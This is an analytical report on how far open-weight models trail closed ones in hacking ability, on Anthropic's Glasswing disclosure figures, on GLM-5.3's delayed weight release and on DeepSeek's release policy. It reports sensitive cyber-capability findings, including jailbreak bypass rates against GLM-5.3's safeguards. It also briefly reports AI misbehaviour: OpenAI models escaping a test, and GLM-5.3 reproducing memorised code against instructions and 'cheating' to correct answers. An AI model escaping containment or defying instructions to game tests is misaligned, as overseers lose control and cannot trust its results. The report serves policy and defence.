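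Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations on 2 June. A week later, according to the website mythos.one, the company launched two related models. Fable 5 passed high-risk requests to a weaker model, while Mythos 5 dropped some of those safeguards for trusted partners. The first partners therefore had Mythos Preview for about nine weeks before the public could use a model of its class, even one with safeguards.

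### How to measure a lag

To measure a capability lag, testers give the same tasks to open-weight and closed models, then look for the earliest closed model that did as well as the open one:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model with the same score

Measuring the lag requires choosing a start date and an end date. Some developers host a model before publishing its weights, and the safeguards disappear only when they publish the weights. Many Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before its announcement on 7 April, so a lag counted from that date slightly understates how long the capability had existed.

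The measure also describes only the past. If an open-weight model published in June matches a closed model from February, the lag is four months, but open models won't necessarily match April's closed models in August. They could take much longer if the April models were an unusually large advance.

### AISI's tests in July 2026

AISI tested GLM-5.2, from June 2026, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both of which it considered candidates for the best open-weight model at hacking. It first used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak code. Of these, 18 suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, and AISI compared average success rates.

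At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on hacking, but in overall ability it matched only GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

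AISI then ran the models on simulated company networks. The main one requires an attacker to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on this test, since it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the strongest hacking models even when new.

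AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months combines GLM-5.2's results on the short tasks and on the networks. The earlier figure of six to ten months came from unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an abuser could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open models through other providers.

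AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it had fewer networks to test on. The networks also had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model stalled, AISI could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

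How much a lag of a few months matters depends on the pace of progress. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. At that pace, a model four to seven months behind could complete tasks roughly 55% to 70% as long as the leading model's. After a jump like the one in April 2026, the same lag would mean a larger difference in ability.

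### Why other tests give other lags

Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and put the lag at six to seven months. GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model on the index. It looked much closer to the frontier on CyberGym alone, where it scored 84.5% in August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That was slightly above Mythos Preview's April score, so the lag on this benchmark was just over four months.

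The results differ partly because a single benchmark tests a narrow skill that developers can train for. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws. An index that combines several tests gives less weight to any one strength.

A benchmark also becomes a poor clock when the best models approach the top score. The error in a lag is roughly the error in the score divided by the speed at which leading models are improving:

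error in months ≈ error in points ÷ points gained per month

The CyberGym score rose by 16.5 points between Opus 4.6 in February and Mythos Preview in April. At that rate, a two-point error in a score shifts the estimated lag by about a week. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the best models found over 85% of the flaws by October. If the best models gained only two points between April and October, the same error shifts the estimated lag by six months.

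In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against comparing all past models on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is useful only for a particular period. Easy tests stop distinguishing the leading models, and nearly every model fails the very hard ones.

Long simulated attacks tend to magnify small differences between models, so two models that look nearly equal on short tasks can perform very differently on a long one. Suppose, as a simplification, that an attack has 32 equally difficult steps and that one failure ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time would complete the attack in 72% of attempts, while a model that succeeds 95% of the time would complete it in only 19%. Real attackers can retry a failed step, which makes the effect smaller.

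In December, AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level, although neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot had published the weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed broadly the same since July.

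| Test of hacking ability | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Just over 4 months |
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks, July | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, index | GLM-5.3 | Leading closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
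| AISI, simulated networks, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

When open models caught up with Mythos Preview itself depends on the test. On CyberGym, it was August. Epoch's index is less clear because the answer depends on the date from which its six-to-seven-month gap is counted back. Counting from GLM-5.3's launch in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview launched, so GLM-5.3 had not yet caught up. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count from October, which gives a date close to Mythos Preview's launch. On long attacks, Kimi K3.1 Pro probably reached Mythos Preview's level by November, seven months after that launch, assuming that Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Preview.

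Defenders should plan around the shortest credible lag rather than an average, because an abuser can choose the best model available. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared general ability scores on 3 December and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

There is no clear sign that the lag will keep shrinking. AISI found a narrower gap in hacking in 2026 than in 2025, but estimates of the gap in general ability listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* rose from about three months in October 2025 to four months in May 2026.

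### What defenders did with the time

The first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In November, however, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), in Infosecurity Magazine, reported that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck had found that only 217 of 37,966 flaws were marked as fixed.

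The 217 fixes and the 10,000 flaws are counts for different software, so they don't show that defenders fixed about 2% of what they found. Most of the 10,000 flaws were in the partners' own products, which the partners repair themselves. Anthropic has published no total for those repairs, so outsiders cannot work out what share the partners fixed.

The 217 fixes are in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans such software and records its findings in a public ledger. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's review against Anthropic's dashboard and found that 217 was the number of ledger entries marked "fixed". The dashboard showed 629 flaws for which maintainers had released a patch, whether or not they had replied to Anthropic's report.

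The larger number in VulnCheck's comparison should be read just as carefully. Anthropic (2026) explains on the dashboard that the 37,966 findings are candidates, and that outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them by 2 November.

| Count | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws found by Anthropic and its partners | More than 10,000 by 22 May | Mostly partners' own software; no public list |
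| Candidate flaws in open-source software | 37,966 by 2 November | All levels of severity, mostly unchecked |
| Candidates confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those that outside firms reviewed |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Includes 3,225 sent without outside review |
| Flaws patched | 629 | Maintainers have released a repair |
| Flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 | The figure VulnCheck used |

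The most useful comparison for open-source software is therefore 629 repairs out of 5,087 reports, or about 12%. That is still low, but it is far above the 0.6% calculated from VulnCheck's two numbers. The rate has risen from about 6% in May, when the dashboard showed 97 repairs out of 1,596 reports (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

The dashboard showed 421 repairs in early September, as Garrity (2026) noted at the time in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and 629 two months later. Maintainers released nearly four repairs a day in the autumn, up from about three a day over the summer. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that repairs had almost stopped, citing the ledger's gain of only 15 between September and November, but the dashboard figures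 do not support this.

Other parts of VulnCheck's criticism are stronger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. The 94.2% confirmation rate includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, reviewed 34 reports from Anthropic and judged that 19 were not security flaws.

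VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The figure is hard to interpret, because attackers may have had little use for the flaws or defenders may have fixed them in time. VulnCheck sells data on security flaws and Anthropic sells access to its models, so both have a commercial interest in how people read these numbers.

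### Why repairs were slow

Finding a flaw makes no one safer until someone has confirmed it, reported it, and written and released a fix, and users have installed the fix. Mythos Preview made discovery much faster, but most of the later work still depended on people. By October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 candidate flaws and reviewed about 6,000 by hand, and it said the bottleneck was its own capacity to check them.

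Maintainers were overloaded too. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average. In May, several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. By then Anthropic had also sent 1,129 unchecked reports at maintainers' request, which reduced its own staff's work but gave maintainers more to sort through.

Companies fixed flaws in their own products much faster than open-source maintainers fixed the flaws Anthropic reported to them. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. In three weeks, companies fixed more than 2,100 flaws in their own code with a tool based on the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7. By then, open-source maintainers had released only 97 fixes for flaws Anthropic had reported.

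Opus 4.7 also makes it harder to credit all the repairs to restricted access. Generally available models could already find many flaws, and some companies would have used those models anyway, so only some of the repairs count as preparation in the earlier delay calculation.

### When restricted access buys protection

Restricted access reduces later harm when fixes reach users before an equally capable model is released without safeguards. Glasswing probably achieved this for some of its partners' products. A company like Mozilla can find a flaw, fix it and update users within weeks, which is much shorter than a lag of four to seven months. Attackers who later use an open-weight model to search the updated software will not find that flaw.

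For much open-source software, the lag was too short for maintainers to patch the flaws Anthropic had reported. On 2 November, about 4,460 of them were still unpatched. At the autumn's rate of nearly four repairs a day, clearing that list would take more than three years. This estimate is rough because many reports will turn out to be duplicates or false alarms and some repairs go uncounted. Still, the list would have to shrink by more than four fifths for maintainers to clear it within seven months at that rate.

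Software can also remain vulnerable after a patch is released, and Anthropic notes that users may not have installed the patches it counts. A published patch can help attackers because it reveals where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open-weight model could use published patches to attack people who had not yet received the update. Organisations that update slowly may therefore gain little from their suppliers' early access. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted by The Next Web, says that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week as a criminal group can.

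Restricting access to Mythos also does little to stop attackers who already have a good enough model. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals gain more from a model they can run privately than from a stronger one they cannot get. On this view, Glasswing guarded against the most advanced attacks while ordinary attacks became easier. The two concerns are compatible, since defenders have to prepare for both kinds of attack.

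A Lawfare commentary concludes that governments should prepare for a time when anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and should put less effort into controlling access. The measured lags support preparing, but they are a weaker argument against restricting access, because a delay of several months is valuable to anyone who can use it, and many defenders had barely begun preparing in April. In late October, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described a wave of critical flaws that was straining the people who respond to attacks, but interpreted the strain as a sign that the system was working.

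Whether a head start helps depends heavily on how much defenders can repair during it. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of its model to Glasswing and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Some of the free use went into repairs, but the volunteers who had to check and fix the flaws were in shorter supply. More money for checking and fixing might have protected more people than another month of restricted access.

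## GLM-5.3: two weeks between hosted launch and published weights

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted model on 14 August 2026 and published the weights on 28 August under an open licence. It delayed the weights because the model had become better at hacking than the company expected. Two weeks was long enough for a quick outside test, or for a software maker to fix a flaw it already knew about. The more thorough independent evaluations came out three to nine weeks after the weights, too late to influence the release.

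### Why Z.ai held the weights back

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since 16 June, according to CAISI. The model card on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training. As Z.ai expanded post-training, the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected".

Axios reported that Z.ai had let the model practise hacking in controlled environments to make it better at finding flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai did not intend the model to improve so much at turning flaws into working attacks (exploits).

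Z.ai's own test results show the difference:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: triggering known flaws | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: building exploits for Chrome | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: exploits completed within two hours, out of 869 | 29 | 36 | 105 | 216 |

CyberGym contains 1,507 known flaws in open-source software. A model passes a task by producing an input that makes the program fail in a detectable way. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the technology company noze, points out that this differs from discovering a new flaw. Scores also depend on how much the model is told. When CyberGym's developers gave one older model more information about each flaw, its success rate rose from about 3% to 17%.

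The other two tests cover building exploits, a later and more dangerous stage. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and gives credit for each step towards taking control of the program. ExploitGym also includes ordinary applications and the core of the Linux operating system. GLM-5.3 completed more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks as its predecessor, and nearly three times as many as Kimi K3, the strongest rival with open weights. Its lead on CyberGym was only a few points. Most of the marginal risk of publishing it therefore came from its ability to build exploits.

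The jump also shows that testing a model before release can miss what it could do after further training. Anyone who judged GLM-5.2 by its scores in June would have underestimated what more training could get out of the same base two months later. A rival company might have been able to repeat that training, but few abusers could have, because it required so many simulated work environments that Z.ai used AI agents to build some of them.

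### Who could use the model before 28 August

Accounts differ on who could use GLM-5.3 in the first two weeks. Axios reported that only selected security partners had access, in controlled environments. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a news article from 18 August, also describes a limited release to trusted partners. But on the same day, noze wrote that people could use GLM-5.3 through an API, and discussed its public documentation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published before the weights were released, lists subscriptions from $18 a month.

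The accounts are compatible if Z.ai reserved special access for security work and sold an ordinary service alongside it, though none of the accounts confirms this. If the public could use the hosted model, its service-level safeguards covered that use for the two weeks before the weights were published, but if only partners had access, the delay kept the model from everyone else, much as OpenAI's delay did with the full GPT-2.

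Z.ai also released GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters instead of 753 billion. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the Flash weights under the permissive MIT licence while the full model's weights were still pending. Le Fil IA (2026) reports that Anthropic, after testing GLM-5.3, got Flash to build a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. Le Fil IA is a French site whose articles AI agents write, and this one summarises another outlet, so the figure needs confirmation. If it is right, part of the capability that Z.ai was holding back was already available to download.

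### The flaws found before launch

The most useful preparation began before the two-week delay. On launch day, Z.ai said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names some of the organisations involved in the trials, including Tsinghua and Nankai universities, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab and the security company Qi An Xin. These partners had therefore been working with GLM-5.3, or an earlier model, for some time, and had more time to prepare than the release delay gave.

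Z.ai keeps a public register of the flaws. According to noze, it listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects on 18 August, including 1,097 rated critical or high. The company Clouditera Security had submitted 56% of the findings, and laboratories at the two universities another 22%. Because outside experts did much of the work, noze attributes the totals to a disclosure programme rather than to a model.

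Only 53 of the findings were public. The other 2,383 were under embargo, meaning that the finders were withholding the details so that maintainers could fix the flaws first. An embargo works as long as other people are unlikely to find the same flaws. From 28 August, anyone with enough hardware could run the same model on the same software. This made the flaws easier to find, though not certain to be found, because the partners had also used their own expertise.

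A rough estimate suggests that open-source maintainers could not have repaired all the flaws in Z.ai's register in two weeks. In the autumn, they released nearly four repairs a day for flaws reported by Anthropic. At that rate, they would release about 55 in two weeks, or 2% of the register. The number could be much higher if Z.ai's partners had reported many flaws long before the launch, or if the work was spread across more maintainers.

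Z.ai also gave defenders a way to use the model without setting it up themselves. It launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, and a programme that lets open-source maintainers have a GLM model check their code. Services like these can continue after the weights are published.

### What the testing changed

At launch, Z.ai said it would use the delay to test the model and strengthen its safety and security controls, with partners doing part of the evaluation. The model card reports no findings from this work and no resulting changes to the safeguards. The CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym scores in the card are the same ones Z.ai announced on 14 August. Either the model's hacking ability stayed the same during the two weeks, or Z.ai did not repeat the tests.

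Later tests suggest that any strengthening achieved little. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an evaluation in which the security research company Irregular used the weights exactly as Z.ai had released them. The model refused none of the 13 simulated attacks it was asked to carry out, so anyone who wanted help with similar tasks would have had no refusals to remove.

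This may reflect a choice as much as a failure, because a model that refuses to build exploits is less useful to someone testing their own software. Z.ai promoted GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders and wrote on X that an open world "must also have an open shield". In the same post, it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

### What independent testers found afterwards

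| Tester | Results published in 2026 | Days after hosted launch | Days after weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 17 September | 34 | 20 |
| Anthropic | 29 September | 46 | 32 |
| Irregular | By 29 October | 76 | 62 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 30 October | 77 | 63 |

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The paper also presents Anthropic's own tests, in which GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to build an exploit (about 12%), compared with 56 (about 14%) for Claude Mythos Preview. The gap is small enough to be due to chance. On this skill, GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview less than five months after Anthropic announced it and restricted it to the defenders in Project Glasswing.

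Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in at least 64% of simulated attempts, while none of them worked on Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued publicly that open weights may make AI less safe, so it had reasons to highlight this result. The comparison is also between a downloadable model and a hosted service, so it shows what an abuser would face in each case, but not that Z.ai is worse than Anthropic at refusal training.

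Irregular's test, based on real incidents, required the model to plan and carry out attacks with many dependent steps. It had to choose a route, coordinate several machines and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

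"At least once" is a generous standard because a model that succeeds in one run out of many counts the same as one that succeeds every time.

Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model released in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3. Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months on its index of hacking ability. Anthropic's test, in which GLM-5.3 nearly tied with Mythos Preview, suggests a shorter lag, probably because building a single exploit is a narrower skill than carrying out a long attack and is the skill Z.ai's training had improved most.

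Japan's AI Safety Institute also studied exploits and rated the model's ability to develop attack code at more than double its predecessor's, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This matches Z.ai's own figures for exploitation.

Irregular put flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original code can notice what someone has changed, but this would not help it find a flaw that was already in the original. A test of this kind can therefore overstate how well a model discovers real flaws. Irregular had also seen closed models draw on remembered code.

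In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach the right answers. This matters to defenders because a company that lets the model work on the company network needs it to stay within its instructions. Irregular advised operators to test for this before giving the model more freedom. By the time the results came out in October, GLM-5.3 was on many private machines, where Z.ai could not correct the fault. Hugging Face has shown 410,074 downloads in one month and 37 compressed versions made by other people.

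### The reply that little has happened

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in early October that warnings about open-weight models had been exaggerated. In April, for example, the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals would be "an actual disaster". Lambert considered GLM-5.3 the first open-weight model to reach that level, and more than a month after its release he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He also suggested that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. He thought attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of an existing trend rather than a sudden change.

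Lambert reconsidered this on 30 October, after a run of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, which people had started to call "Black October". He mostly stood by his argument but was "nervous" about it, and noted that he is not a security expert. He expects an expensive change in how companies write and maintain software, and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for it.

One of his points is that an attack requires several steps. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it with a vulnerable version of Firefox. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, and then do something with the files. A model that is better at building exploits makes one step easier, but if the other steps are harder, successful attacks may increase much less than test scores.

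Defenders also gain from open weights. In July, Hugging Face suffered a breach involving OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. According to Axios, safeguards on leading US models prevented them from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reported the case at the time. People tend to overlook that safeguards can hinder defenders, because an analyst studying an attack asks many of the same questions as an attacker.

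Saxe (2026) makes a broader case for wide access in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, arguing that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. A skilled team of attackers could already break into almost any organisation without AI, so it gains less from the new tools. Saxe also points out that AI capable of deceiving people has been widely available for years without transforming crime.

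These advantages depend on defenders using the models, and Saxe agrees that what matters is who adopts them and how fast. Large software companies can adopt the models quickly, but a small hospital may have nobody to do it. The comparison with skilled attackers also leaves out the people GLM-5.3 might help most, who could not have carried out such attacks before.

### What an absence of attributed attacks can show

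When people misuse a hosted model, the provider may notice, which is how OpenAI could report on state-backed hackers using its models in 2024. When someone runs a private copy of GLM-5.3, nobody else has a log of how they use it. The victim of an attack usually can't tell whether a model helped to prepare it, or which one. Most public evidence of AI misuse will therefore come from hosted models, even if attackers use open-weight models just as much.

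A small calculation shows how little a count of zero can rule out. Suppose investigators identify the model in a share *q* of the attacks that use it, and that *n* such attacks have taken place. If the cases are independent, the chance that they have identified none is:

P(no attributed attacks) = (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 2%, this chance is about 36% after 50 attacks and still about 5% after 150. These numbers are invented, but for any small *q*, dozens of attacks can happen without anyone linking one to the model. The first such link also takes time, because attackers first have to build the model into their tools, and victims may not discover an intrusion for months.

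If GLM-5.3 had allowed criminals to shut down hospitals or banks across a country, people would have noticed even without knowing which model was responsible. The lack of such events in the first weeks after publication is therefore evidence for Lambert's main claim, which was about a societal disaster. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model caused a moderate increase in ordinary crime.

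The incidents since then are hard to interpret. Lambert's examples from October include serious flaws in PHP, a language behind many websites, and in GitLab, a service for storing code. He also mentions a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but does not link any of these incidents to GLM-5.3. A large number of newly disclosed flaws may mean that defenders are finding them first. Closed models were improving over the same period, so a rise in attacks after 28 August would not by itself show that GLM-5.3 caused it.

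Investigators can sometimes find traces of open tools. Axios reported that, in the week of the launch, the security company Dream said someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The attack happened before the GLM-5.3 weights were public, so attackers already had usable open tools, which makes it harder to isolate the contribution of any single later release.

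### Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max

Other Chinese developers left similar gaps that summer. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max had a gap of about ten days in August. Neither gap has a documented safety purpose comparable to Z.ai's. A simpler explanation is that developers increasingly keep a few weeks of exclusive access before releasing weights, as Lambert's co-host Florian Brand said in the podcast episode *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026). Moonshot did so again in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

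Developers have a commercial reason to delay publishing weights. While a developer is the only host, everyone who wants the model has to buy access from it. Once the weights are out, other companies can host the same model and compete on price. A short delay therefore benefits the developer even if nobody tests the model in that time, so a delay alone is weak evidence of concern about safety. Z.ai's delay fits this commercial pattern, although Z.ai gave a specific safety reason and made arrangements with partners.

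The gap before the release of the Kimi K3 weights did allow one useful test. AISI and CAISI jointly tested the hosted model and published preliminary results on 23 July, a week after the launch and four days before the weights were released. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks. The most capable closed models, tested with their service-level safeguards switched off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

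The institutes also ran Kimi K3 on the 32-step simulated company network that AISI had used for GLM-5.2. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

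Kimi K3 was a clear step up for open-weight models but remained well behind the leading closed ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites the result as a sign that alarm about open weights may exceed the threat. But a test of one open-weight model is weak evidence about the next. Three weeks after the institutes published their result, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which completed almost three times as many ExploitGym tasks as Kimi K3.

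The Kimi K3 test also shows that a short hosted period weakens the evidence. Moonshot's hosting setup limited which tests the institutes could run, and they had to estimate the model's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, which left a wide margin of error. A developer could avoid this by giving official testers the weights privately before publication.

### Which uses of two weeks could outlast publication

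Repairing flaws is the use of the delay most likely to have a lasting effect, because an installed repair also works against modified copies of GLM-5.3. But serious flaws in Anthropic's programme took about two weeks to repair on average, and installation takes longer. A two-week delay therefore mostly helps with flaws that someone found and reported before the hosted launch. Z.ai's partners had many of these, but if they had started looking on 14 August, most of the repairs would have come after the weights were published.

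In the earlier delay calculation, hosted safeguards alone gave a two-week wait about 2% of the benefit of permanent hosting. If the register led to even a few dozen repairs of serious flaws in widely used software, those repairs could easily have mattered more than anything the filters on Z.ai's service blocked. But the repairs would be partly due to work done before the launch, which would have helped even if Z.ai had published the weights on the first day.

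Extra refusal training would be a poor use of the two weeks because it is so easy to undo, and two weeks is too short to train a new base model on filtered data.

Testing has lasting value only if a bad result can change what happens next. Z.ai announced at launch, before its partners had finished their evaluation, that it would release the weights in two weeks. It could still have postponed the release, as OpenAI did twice with gpt-oss, but a public date makes that harder, and Z.ai named no result that would have led it to wait. Waiting for CAISI's assessment would have delayed publication by about five weeks, and waiting for Irregular's would have delayed it by eleven. Those testers might have worked faster with early access to the weights, since the joint test of Kimi K3 took only a week.

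Advance warning can also help defenders after the delay ends. From 14 August, anyone who ran computer systems knew that a model much better at building exploits would be free to download at the end of the month. They could bring forward updates, disconnect old machines and watch more closely for intrusions. Two weeks is enough for some of that work, particularly in large organisations with security staff. Attackers could read the same announcement, but had less to prepare because they only had to wait for the download.

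## Company rules for publishing weights: DeepSeek and Thinking Machines

When Z.ai announced a date for publishing GLM-5.3's weights, it named no test result that would have made it wait. Under their written rules, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines decide whether to publish a model's weights separately from whether to offer it as a hosted service. DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest models already available, while Thinking Machines considers whether defenders are ready for it. Neither company specifies how long a delay would last, and each decides for itself whether it has met its conditions.

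### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on large-scale risks on 3 December 2026. The document had disappeared from the company's website by the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site 观察者网 based on copies that social media users had saved. The article gives no reason for the removal. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), published a day later, treats the policy as current and does not mention the removal. DeepSeek may have been correcting the file or reconsidering the rules, so it is unclear whether they still apply.

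DeepSeek offers its models through its website and API, and as downloadable weights. Under the policy, a model needs separate approval for each channel, so approval for the hosted service does not automatically allow open release. The company assesses four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation covers persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or a few people who make important decisions. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model.

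*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026) reports that for each risk, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards in that channel make the risk acceptable. The question about tendencies is more useful for a hosted service than for published weights. A model that can deceive people but seldom tries to is safer than one that often tries, but anyone who holds the weights can change its tendencies by fine-tuning.

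DeepSeek also has to test every candidate for open release with service-level safeguards switched off. Nothing in the press accounts of the policy indicates that it first trains the model to stop refusing harmful requests, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Thinking Machines did with Inkling. If DeepSeek skips that step, its tests cover the model as released but not a version that someone has retrained for misuse.

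### The three levels

DeepSeek assigns each model a level by comparing it with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed models available through an API. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that the company makes these comparisons separately for each risk area, because a model with average overall scores may still be unusually good at hacking.

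| Level | Ability in one risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without service-level safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | No release unless a red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin; committee approval |

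A red line marks a risk that DeepSeek considers intolerable whatever other developers have done. The company takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory that sets five across the four areas. To judge how close a model comes to a line, analysts consider where people would use it, who might pose a threat, and which abilities would make the harm possible.

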